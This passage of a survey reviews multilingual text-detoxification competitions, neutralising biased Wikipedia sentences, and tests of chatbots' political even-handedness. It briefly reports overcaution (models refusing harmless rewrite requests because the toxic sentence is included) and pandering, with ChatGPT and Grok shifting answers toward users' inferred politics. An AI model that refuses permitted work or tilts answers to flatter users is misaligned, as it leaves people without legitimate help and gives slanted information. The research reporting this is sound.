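Different systems won the automatic and human evaluations in 2024. SmurfCat, which won the automatic evaluation, fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual sequence-to-sequence model. It generated several rewrites and kept the one that scored best on the competition's own style and similarity measures. Dementieva and colleagues warn that a public leaderboard encouraged some teams to fit their systems to the metric. Human readers preferred SomethingAwful, which prompted an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 70B with ten examples and used mT0-XL for Amharic.

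The 2024 automatic measure matched readers' ratings poorly in some languages. Human rewrites in Chinese scored only 0.201 on it, while readers gave them 0.925. Its fluency score measured how many short strings of characters a rewrite shared with a human version. A fluent rewrite with a new structure may share few of these strings, so small edits tend to score higher.

The 2025 organisers replaced it with a model for judging translations and changed the style and similarity measures, so scores from the two years aren't comparable. Under the new measures, the score for copying the original sentence unchanged rose from 0.126 to 0.475. Since similarity and fluency cannot exceed 1, the copies must have averaged at least 0.475 for style, although they were exactly as toxic as the originals. In the human ratings, a pair likewise got 0.5 for style when readers found neither sentence more offensive,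 so a perfect copy would score about 0.5.

The 2025 winner on the automatic measure closed about 55% of the gap between the score for copying and the score for the human rewrites. When a model judged the output, the best system closed 97% of the gap. Some systems even scored higher than people under the model judge in five languages, including Hebrew, where the human rewrites scored 0.528 and the automatic winner's scored 0.681. On the automatic measure, the human rewrites in Hebrew had scored higher, at 0.772 compared with 0.531.

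*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025), the paper on the winning system, gives a reason to doubt the judge on Hebrew. Dang and D'Elia read 150 of the system's rewrites in each language. In Hebrew, where much of the data was political argument, the system sometimes removed legitimate criticism and sometimes left implied hostility in place. About 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless. In French and Italian, the system replaced crude insults with milder ones meaning "idiots".

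Dang and D'Elia's system was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a small number of added weights trained for the task. They prompted it to find the toxic words, work out the remaining content, rewrite the sentence and check the result. The prompt also included three similar examples and a list of the rude words in the input. They report that the system generated three rewrites and kept the one with the highest joint score, calculated with a human rewrite as the reference. This step would be impossible in ordinary use, because a new post has no human rewrite. The system scored only 0.010 higher than an mT0 model from the previous year.

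In the 2024 human evaluation, at least one system outscored the human rewrites in English, Spanish, German and Russian. Models can therefore match crowdworkers at removing rude words from short sentences in well-resourced languages. The six languages added in 2025 had no training pairs, and the best system scored 0.643 on the automatic measure in those languages, compared with 0.847 for human rewrites.

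### Training on synthetic pairs

Human-written pairs are scarce outside English and Russian, so Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues used language models to write them in *SynthDetoxM* (2025). Nine open models, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, were shown a few examples and rewrote toxic sentences from existing collections. The researchers then ranked the candidates by style score multiplied by similarity score. Unchanged copies tend to have a low style score and refusals a low similarity score, so this ranking removes many of both. The final dataset has 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, Spanish, French and Russian.

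They trained mT0-XL on these pairs and compared it with prompted models on the 2024 test sentences, which did not include French. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, was the best of the eight prompted models in all three languages.

| System | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |
| mT0-XL, all synthetic pairs | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
| mT0-XL, 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
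| mT0-XL, 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, prompted with ten examples | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |

When trained on all the synthetic pairs, the model beat every prompted model, although it has only about 3 billion parameters. It lost to Qwen in Spanish when trained on 400 pairs per language. Training on synthetic pairs also worked slightly better than training on the same number of human pairs. GPT-4o preferred the rewrites from the model trained on the full synthetic set to those from the model trained on human pairs in 59% of cases, and the reverse in 19%.

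The trained models' advantage over prompted models is less certain than the table suggests. Moskovskiy and colleagues selected their training pairs by style and similarity, which are two of the three parts of the joint score. The third was the character comparison from 2024, which they call unsuitable for detoxification. They did not test any proprietary models. In the competitions, trained models won on the automatic measures, but prompted models won when human readers judged in 2024 and when a model judged in 2025. All the trained models in the table scored below SmurfCat, which reached 0.678 in German, 0.562 in Spanish and 0.634 in Russian.

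### What translation loses

One way to handle languages without training pairs is to translate the sentence into English, rewrite it and translate it back. Both competitions included such a pipeline, with BART trained on ParaDetox doing the rewriting. In 2025 it scored 0.684 in English, where no translation was needed, but only 0.290 in Chinese, 0.254 in Tatar and 0.133 in Hinglish. Copying the original sentence would have scored higher in all three. Russian was an exception at 0.696.

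Some of the loss is ordinary translation error. Dan and colleagues note that translation changes meaning most in dialect and mixed-language text, and that translation systems can themselves add or hide toxic content. Moskovskiy and colleagues point out that insults also differ between languages, so a literal translation may hide an insult from the English model or make harmless text look insulting.

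Translated training data has a similar weakness. Dang and D'Elia machine-translated 3,600 pairs from the original nine languages into each of the six new ones. Their system came first in five of these languages but fifth in Tatar, where it scored 0.556. The winner in Tatar scored 0.617 and had added a replacement list of Tatar words. Dang and D'Elia's system also repeatedly missed a vulgar expression from South American Spanish, even though Spanish is widely spoken.

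### Refusals and unwanted advice

Aligned models tend to refuse harmless requests because of their wording. This is a particular problem here, since a request to rewrite a toxic sentence has to include it. Moskovskiy and colleagues trained a separate classifier to find and remove refusals from their synthetic data. SomethingAwful's developers used a model altered to stop refusing, and it won the human evaluation. However, removing a model's refusals for one task also removes them for others.

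Language models can also change more than the toxicity of a sentence. For the Hebrew collection in TextDetox 2025, a language model drafted the rewrites, and its prompt included examples of unsolicited advice as a mistake to avoid. The people who corrected the drafts were told to watch for excessive softening, missing content and new information. The French team also tried language models, but found biases in the models' rewrites and had a person write all 600 instead.

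### When the hostility is the message

A rewrite can remove a sentence's hostility and keep its meaning only if the sentence has some content apart from the hostility. Removing "damn" from "This film is damn good" changes little. But the hostile claim is the whole content of "you are worthless", so a rewrite must either keep that claim in polite words or change the meaning.

Such sentences are common in the data. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) reports that annotators rewrote 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German sentences and 1,007 of 2,328 Hindi ones. For Japanese, an annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and rewrote only 600, mostly because the others were toxic throughout. The French team used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether a person could detoxify each sentence, and it rejected about half of the most toxic sentences and 22%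 of the milder ones. The competitions exclude such sentences, so their scores measure performance on the easier part of the problem.

Even among the remaining sentences, some rewrites keep the hostile claim. One human-written Russian example in *SynthDetoxM* changes a statement that a woman's husband "needs to be impaled" to one that he "needs to be severely punished". Perspective's score falls from 0.553 to 0.029, but the other classifier still gives the milder version a 98.8% probability of being toxic. The disagreement is understandable, since the wording is civil but the sentence still calls for somebody to suffer. Other rewrites change the claim, as in a synthetic Russian pair where a crude insult to the readers becomes "you are wrong".

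*LLM in the Loop* (2025) extends the task to hate speech, where this conflict is hardest to avoid. GPT-4o-mini did all three of the crowdworkers' jobs, which were writing the new sentences, checking their meaning and checking them for offence. The resulting dataset, ParaDeHate, contains 8,276 pairs. Using one model for every step is cheap, but a model that fails to detect politely worded contempt when writing may well miss it again when checking.

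Anger can be part of the meaning too. A language model classified 24.3% of the 600 French rewrites as less emotionally intense than the original, and counted these as successes. That seems harmless for a complaint about a late train, but a political protest may lose some of its meaning. Dang and D'Elia warn that heavy-handed detoxification can amount to censorship, especially for minorities who use social media to express dissent. Moskovskiy and colleagues therefore want tools to suggest a rewrite and leave the choice to the writer. This protects the writer's meaning, but not the target of an insult if the writer declines the rewrite. A polite rewrite of a threat could even be worse for moderators than the original, because it would be harder to detect.

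## Rewriting slanted sentences into neutral ones

A sentence can be polite and still biased. In "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR", the word "pilfered" presents one video game's resemblance to another as theft. A Wikipedia editor changed it to "based on". Most research on neutralising sentences trains models on edits like this one, so its results depend on Wikipedia's definition of neutral.

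### Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy

The policy requires articles to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to their prominence. Articles should describe disputes without joining in. Editors must not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions.

Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, divide Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy into tone, which concerns wording, and due weight, which concerns how much space each view gets. An article on the Earth, for example, should not treat the flat-Earth view as an equal rival. Neutrality doesn't require a middle position, and a fair summary of the sources may be very negative. Johnson and colleagues note that most quantitative research measures only tone, which a program can judge from the text alone. Judging due weight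 also requires knowing what the article leaves out.

### The Wiki Neutrality Corpus

Pryzant and colleagues collected examples of neutralised sentences from Wikipedia's edit history, starting with 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor gave neutrality as a reason. They dropped revisions that changed more than one sentence, altered more than half the words, fixed spelling or grammar, or added references. They matched each old sentence with its new version by word overlap, which gave 181,496 pairs. They also kept 385,639 neighbouring sentences that the editors had not changed, as examples of neutral text.

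Pryzant and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 pairs by hand:

| Type | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: one-sided or judgemental wording | 57.7% | "Jewish forces overcome Arab militants" | "Jewish forces overcome Arab forces" |
| Epistemological: wording that makes a claim seem more or less certain | 25.0% | "books revealing a vast world conspiracy" | "books alleging a vast world conspiracy" |
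| Demographic: assumptions about a social group | 11.7% | "mankind's perceived idea of hell" | "humanity's perceived idea of hell" |

The other 5.6% were noise. In the second example, the right edit depends on facts outside the sentence. If the conspiracy were real, "revealing" would be accurate, and "alleging" would make a fact look like an opinion. Pryzant and colleagues therefore suggest adding fact-checking to future systems.

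### MODULAR and CONCURRENT

Pryzant and colleagues built two systems. MODULAR first finds the biased words and then edits the sentence. Its detector gives each word i a probability of being biased:

pᵢ = σ(bᵢ · W₁ + eᵢ · W₂ + c)

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The vector bᵢ comes from BERT and represents the word in its context, including the article's topic. The vector eᵢ records whether the word is on lists of suspicious words, such as verbs that presuppose a claim is true. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and c so that pᵢ is high for words the human editor changed or deleted and low for the rest.

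The editing part turns each word of the sentence into a vector hᵢ, then generates a new sentence from these vectors by copying words or choosing new ones. It first trains on the neutral sentences. A program slightly shuffles the words of each sentence and drops about a quarter of them, and the editing part learns to restore the original.

A single learned vector v, called the join embedding, connects the two parts:

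hᵢ′ = hᵢ + pᵢ × v

Suppose v is (2, −1). If "pilfered" has vector (1, 1) and probability 0.9, its new vector is (2.8, 0.1). If "gameplay" has vector (0, 3) and probability 0.01, its vector barely changes, to (0.02, 2.99). The editing part learns to replace words that had a lot of v added and to copy the others. The join embedding works much like a steering vector whose strength varies from word to word, except that training sets v directly.

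Most words in a neutralised sentence also occur in the original, so a model could do well in training by copying everything. Pryzant and colleagues therefore give new words more weight in the loss:

loss = −Σᵢ λᵢ × log P(wordᵢ | original sentence, earlier words)

Here λᵢ is 1.3 for a word that does not occur in the original and 1 for any other. (A further term discourages repetition.)

A user can overrule the detector by setting the probabilities manually. In the headline "Paul Ryan desperately searches for a new focus amid Russia scandal", the system deletes "desperately" if the user chooses that word. If the user chooses "scandal" instead, the headline ends with the meaningless phrase "amid Russia".

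CONCURRENT learns to find and fix bias in one step, without a separate detector. BERT encodes the sentence, and a decoder like MODULAR's generates the new one. CONCURRENT is easier to train than MODULAR, but a user can't see which words it treats as biased or choose different ones.

#### Results on single-word edits

Pryzant and colleagues tested both systems on 1,000 sentences in which the editor had changed or deleted just one word. Crowdworkers compared each original with its new version without knowing which was which. They rated the difference in bias and fluency from −2 to 2, where a negative number means the new version is less biased or less fluent. They rated the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

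| Version | Exact match with the editor | Bias | Fluency | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's top word deleted | 38.2% | −0.32 | −0.25 | 1.11 |
| MODULAR | 45.8% | −0.47 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| CONCURRENT | 44.9% | −0.42 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.55 | −0.08 | 1.13 |

Exact match understates the systems' performance, because a sentence often has more than one neutral version. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 of the systems' errors. About 41% were valid neutralisations that differed from the editor's version, and in another 38% the system had changed nothing. If the 41% figure is typical, MODULAR succeeded on about 68% of the sentences.

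The editors' own versions changed the meaning more than either system's did, as expected, since removing a presupposition changes what a sentence claims. Measures that reward similarity to the original, such as the joint score for detoxified sentences, may therefore not be reliable here. Word overlap with the editor's version is not very informative either. On BLEU, a common overlap score with a maximum of 100, an unchanged copy of the original gets 91.3 and MODULAR gets 93.5.

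Single-word edits make up only about 31% of the corpus and are probably among the easiest, but people still find them hard. Crowdworkers identified the word the editor had changed 54% of the time, compared with 76% for MODULAR's detector.

Pryzant and colleagues also tested the systems on partisan books, news headlines and Donald Trump's speeches. MODULAR reduced bias about as much as it had on Wikipedia, but CONCURRENT's effect was statistically significant only for headlines. Some edits are questionable. For example, both systems replaced "activists" with "critics" in a sentence about people who had filed a lawsuit, though "critics" is hardly more neutral and might not be accurate.

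### Bias implied by a sentence

"Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" makes Mey look passive, though it states no opinion. If a writer describes women this way more often than men, the verbs imply a stereotype. *PowerTransformer* (Ma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this implied bias by changing the verbs, so that Mey "pursued her dream to be a doctor".

The method uses an existing list of verbs, each marked as giving the person who acts high, neutral or low agency. It works in three steps:

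1. Replace every verb that signals the sentence's level of agency with a blank.
2. Give the sentence to a language model, together with the level of agency wanted.
3. While the model writes the new sentence, raise the logits of verbs that have this level.

The model learns by restoring missing verbs in short stories and paraphrasing film subtitles, so it needs no pairs of biased and corrected sentences. In tests on switching between high and low agency, 86% of its sentences had the intended level, compared with 13% for a version of PPLM adapted to rewriting. These tests scored the model using the same list of verbs that guided it, but human readers also preferred its results for agency.

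The edits often change what happens in the sentence. "Darla wanted a soft drink" became "Darla ordered a soft drink", and "Allie was failing science class" became "Allie was taking science class". Ma and colleagues accept such changes because a strict paraphrase would keep the bias. That is reasonable for a novelist who wants suggestions, but a reporter who used the second edit would be hiding a fact. The automatic measure of meaning averaged 0.96 out of 1, so changes like these evidently don't lower it much.

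Ma and colleagues also revised 767 film scripts in which women had less agency than men. They rewrote only the sentences about women, to narrow the gap. The method had no target for the size of the gap, so women ended up with more agency than men, by a much wider margin than men had held before.

He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, hide the group instead. They worked with reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme, where the choice of adjectives can reveal an applicant's gender even without "he" or "she". A classifier finds the words that reveal the most, the program masks them, and a sequence-to-sequence model fills the gaps. While this model writes, the method shifts its internal states as PPLM does, but towards a sentence that leaves the classifier undecided. With C groups, it minimises:

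loss = −(1/C) Σₐ log P(group a | new sentence)

For two groups, the loss is about 1.20 if the classifier gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. It reaches its minimum, about 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%.

In one letter, an applicant's course "made this lovely girl really popular in classroom". In the rewrite, it "made this young student really shine in classroom". Across the letters, the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 92% to 52%, close to chance. Masking and refilling without the shift lowered it only to 75%, partly because the model could fill a gap with "man".

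To check that the letters were still useful, He and colleagues used another classifier to predict from them whether the university had admitted the applicant. Its accuracy hardly changed (63.2% before rewriting and 63.0% after), but a classifier this weak can't show much about what the letters lost. He and colleagues warn that removing bias may also remove meaningful information, and they recommend that a person check every rewrite.

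### General-purpose models in 2024

Pryzant and colleagues trained their systems on Wikipedia's edits. By 2024, a user could instead give a chatbot Wikipedia's neutrality policy to apply. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium in *Seeing Like an AI* (2026, first posted in 2024).

In the first task, the models classified single sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as biased or neutral. Half were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best prompt reached 64% accuracy, and the average was 58%. Supplying the policy made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 labeled too many sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral.

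The models seemed to rely on strongly subjective words. They flagged a sentence about an advertisement calling Barack Obama a hypocrite, even though the sentence only reported the advertisement's opinion. The task was also harder than it sounds, because the models did not have the surrounding article and the correct answer was one editor's decision.

GPT-4 did better when it only had to rewrite sentences that an editor had already judged biased. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. Excluding common function words, GPT-4 added or removed 13.9 words per sentence, compared with 3.8 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary reduced the extra changes, but it then missed more of the words that the editors had removed.

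GPT-4's extra changes varied in quality. Where an editor deleted "noted" before a photographer's name, one GPT-4 version called him "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is just as flattering. In a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic, the editor changed "can treat" to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". GPT-4's version is arguably more neutral, because the editor's version states an unproven benefit as fact.

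Crowdworkers who compared the versions without knowing their source chose GPT-4's as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest grammatical polish may have influenced both judgements. The 147 crowdworkers resemble Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, who would have to check every additional change.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still need help to apply the policy. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) collected 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss neutrality disputes. The paper divided the policy's roughly 15,000 words into short rules, each with a condition and an action. A model then checked which conditions applied to a sentence and passed only the matching actions to the model that rewrote it. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which an AI judge considered the violation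 fixed.

| Instructions | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No policy text | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the matching rules | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The policy text helped both models greatly, whereas it had not helped the 2024 models detect bias. Choosing the matching rules added much less, only about five sentences for DeepSeek-V4. Compared with using no policy text, it also lowered the score for preserving the original content from 4.70 to 4.13 out of 5. Two people checked the judge on 40 cases and ranked the methods in the same order. But even with the best method, nearly a third of the violations remained, and the test included only violations within a single sentence.

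In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models for the task. Their free toolkit marks each biased phrase, labels the bias by type and severity, explains the decision, and suggests a replacement. It also rewrites the whole text. They tested two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 350 news samples, half of them biased, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

By the judge's ratings, the larger version removed 61% of the bias and the smaller one 58%. The complete rewrites from both scored only about 3.1 out of 5 for quality. The smaller version found more of the biased words (85%, against 71%), but it was also more likely to edit text that was already neutral. Radwan and colleagues report no results for an untrained model or a human editor, so it isn't clear how much the training helped. They describe the toolkit as an assistant for human reviewers and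 warn that small models may miss subtle framing.

Models trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus are still in use. *AutoJourn* (2026) presents a tool for AI-written news with a "Neutralise Bias" button that runs such models. The models lowered a classifier's estimated probability of bias by 82% to 85%. But a classifier that relies on subjective words would give a good score to any edit that deletes them, even one that made the text less accurate.

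AI judges can also be unreliable. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four models rated the neutrality of text from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. All four gave the same rating to only 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of the Grokipedia texts, although their ratings were usually within one point of each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was about 0.4, well below the figures above 0.9 that some toxicity judges reach. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that models overestimate how well their own edits to partisan headlines work on readers from the other side. Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that AI text often violates the neutrality policy, and they revised it heavily before using it.

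### What sentence editing cannot reach

A sentence can be true and neutrally worded but still slant an article, as when a story about a mayor's new school policy mentions that a former business partner once sued her. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) covers this kind of slant, called informational bias, in which tangential, speculative or background information sways the reader. *In Plain Sight* (2019) found far more informational bias than biased wording in a collection of annotated news articles. Almost half of the informational bias (48.7%) was inside quotations, which an editor can't reword without misquoting someone.

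A sentence editor can't add missing facts either, because it doesn't know what they are, but comparing several reports of the same event can help. In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), a model wrote one article from politically opposed ones. It removed mostly informational bias and left much of the biased wording, so the method complements sentence editing. This works partly because a detail found on only one side is often slanted. But such a detail can also be a true fact that the other side chose to leave out.

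The choice of sources causes similar difficulties. Wikipedia allows biased sources if they are reliable. A government statement, for example, is good evidence of the government's position, but an article built only on such statements would be one-sided however carefully an editor worded it. Johnson and colleagues point out that even if every article is balanced, the encyclopedia as a whole may still cover one political side's scandals more thoroughly than the other's.

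Sentence editing can also create false balance by presenting a settled question as an open one. Attributing a claim to somebody is an easy way to make it look neutral, and this is often right when the claim is disputed. But "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", an example from Johnson and colleagues, presents a fact as an opinion. A model trained on thousands of edits like "revealing" to "alleging" may learn to add doubt whether or not the evidence justifies it.

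Finally, a neutral tone can hide true but negative facts. In one pair from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, an editor changed a man's "exploitation of leased labor" to "use of leased labor". If reliable sources document exploitation, the new version is less accurate, and a model trained on the pair learns to make the same change elsewhere. When Pryzant and colleagues told MODULAR to replace "massacre" in another sentence, it wrote "incident". General-purpose models may do something similar, since *CLEAR* (2025) cites several studies in which models wrote more positively than people. Johnson and colleagues note that calling somebody a dictator may be biased in one context and a fair reflection of the sources in another. A rewriting system would have to check the sources as well as the sentence to tell the difference.

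## Neutral answers to contested political questions

An editor who neutralises a sentence starts from existing text. When a user asks a chatbot "Should the rich pay more tax?", the model writes the whole answer, so it also selects the arguments, their order and their length. The answer can therefore be slanted even if a Wikipedia editor would accept every sentence in it.

Companies have political reasons to show that their models are neutral. Fortune (2025) describes a Trump administration campaign against "woke AI", during which Anthropic published its method for measuring political bias. The companies' scores are useful evidence, but the companies have a stake in the result.

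### Instructions and trained traits

One of the two ways Anthropic steers its chatbot Claude is through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation in the company's app. Under the instructions described in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several views where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If asked, it should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that their supporters would accept.

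A system prompt is easy to change, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude does not always follow it. Businesses that use Claude through the developer interface can also configure it to take a side. Anthropic therefore also trains the model, using reinforcement learning to reward responses that better match a written set of desired traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This resembles preference training, but the goal comes from a written description of character.

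Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral was enough to make more users trust them.

### What counts as equal treatment

Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of opposing requests. eWeek gives the example "Argue why the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare", paired with the same request using "weakens" (the Act is a 2010 US law that extended health insurance). Both requests ask for a one-sided text, so one-sidedness is not a fault. The grader checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Measuring social bias by the difference between texts about two groups follows the same idea.

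Anthropic's 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic separately counted refusals and answers that acknowledged the opposing view. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the opposing view in only 35% of its answers, so a model can score as even-handed if its answers are equally one-sided in both directions.

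The comparison between companies is less reliable. Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably change the result. A Claude model also graded Claude. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement when most pairs pass. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

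Scores have since risen close to the maximum. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The company's next election post, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, reports 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run site found no stated number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99%. In its own test of 36 pairs, two judge models from other companies passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. This is consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, because a model that was even-handed 95% of the time would still have a 16% chance of passing all 36.

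### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer on its own. The grader, GPT-5 with reasoning, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

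OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. On the US border, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angry conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the angry liberal one includes the phrase "racist border militarization". The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral.

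On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers must be higher. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, broadly defined. If ChatGPT's share were similar, fewer than about 0.2% of its political answers would show signs of bias. That is still low, but outside tests give a very different impression.

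### Short answers and forced choices

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% |
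| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. Claude's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's scores, because a model may write equally good essays for and against a policy on request, yet give only one side when a user asks an open question. The Post also examined only short answers, as Digital Trends points out, and these leave less room for a second side.

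The results for Arya and Grok suggest that marketing a model as conservative, or as an alternative to "woke" AI, does not make it so. But Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched the public stance of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody had deliberately adjusted the model on certain topics.

A forced choice produces even more extreme results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Convovo instructed them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

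Few people seem to ask models how to vote. In Anthropic's October sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) also reports that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. A model's hidden political lean could matter more in these contests because voters know less about them.

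### Six models on Swedish politics

Most political writing requests don't ask for the model's opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on tasks such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs. The study combined 107 proposals, most from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable), which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in all.

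Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), and the average over the neutral prompts is the model's position on that proposal. For a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 balanced, 17 mostly con and 20 only con:

position = (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also much more favourable to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03), and it took a harder line on several questions about crime. GPT was unusually cautious, and its texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. When the prompt asked for a favourable or an unfavourable text, all the models usually complied.

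No model opposed any proposal in most of its neutral texts. The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible, since one "neutral" prompt is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favors adoption.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models' positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

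Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The voter guides record each party as agreeing or disagreeing, mildly or completely, but never as neutral. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on every question, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. The model would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics.

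Chalmers University of Technology presents the result as reassuring in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*. But a model can also reach the middle by writing strongly for a proposal in some texts and strongly against it in others. Humans have also not finished checking Gemini's labels.

### The same question from different users

The Chalmers team sent each prompt without any history, but ChatGPT can remember a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, measured the effect of this memory. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 users in five states let a browser extension ask election questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

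The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The researchers first measured how much two answers differed under the same setting, then how much more answers differed between settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side, or a little under a tenth of a point. Individual answers could move further. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory got one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate.

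Open voting advice was very rare, with 2 recommendations in 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. OpenAI says its tone and style settings change how ChatGPT communicates facts, but not the facts themselves. Memory is a different feature, but the audit suggests that selection and emphasis can be enough to favour a side.

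*AI Pandering*, a 2026 preprint, reports a related effect in longer conversations. In its tests, language models played users with different politics, and both ChatGPT and Grok adapted to the ideology they could infer.

### Why the results differ

The tests set different tasks and use different definitions of neutral:

| Test | Task | A neutral result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help each of two opposing sides | Equally good help for both |
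| OpenAI | Answer questions with five political slants | None of the five faults |
| Washington Post | Answer political questions briefly | Both sides in one answer |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write Swedish texts about a proposal | Support and opposition balance out |
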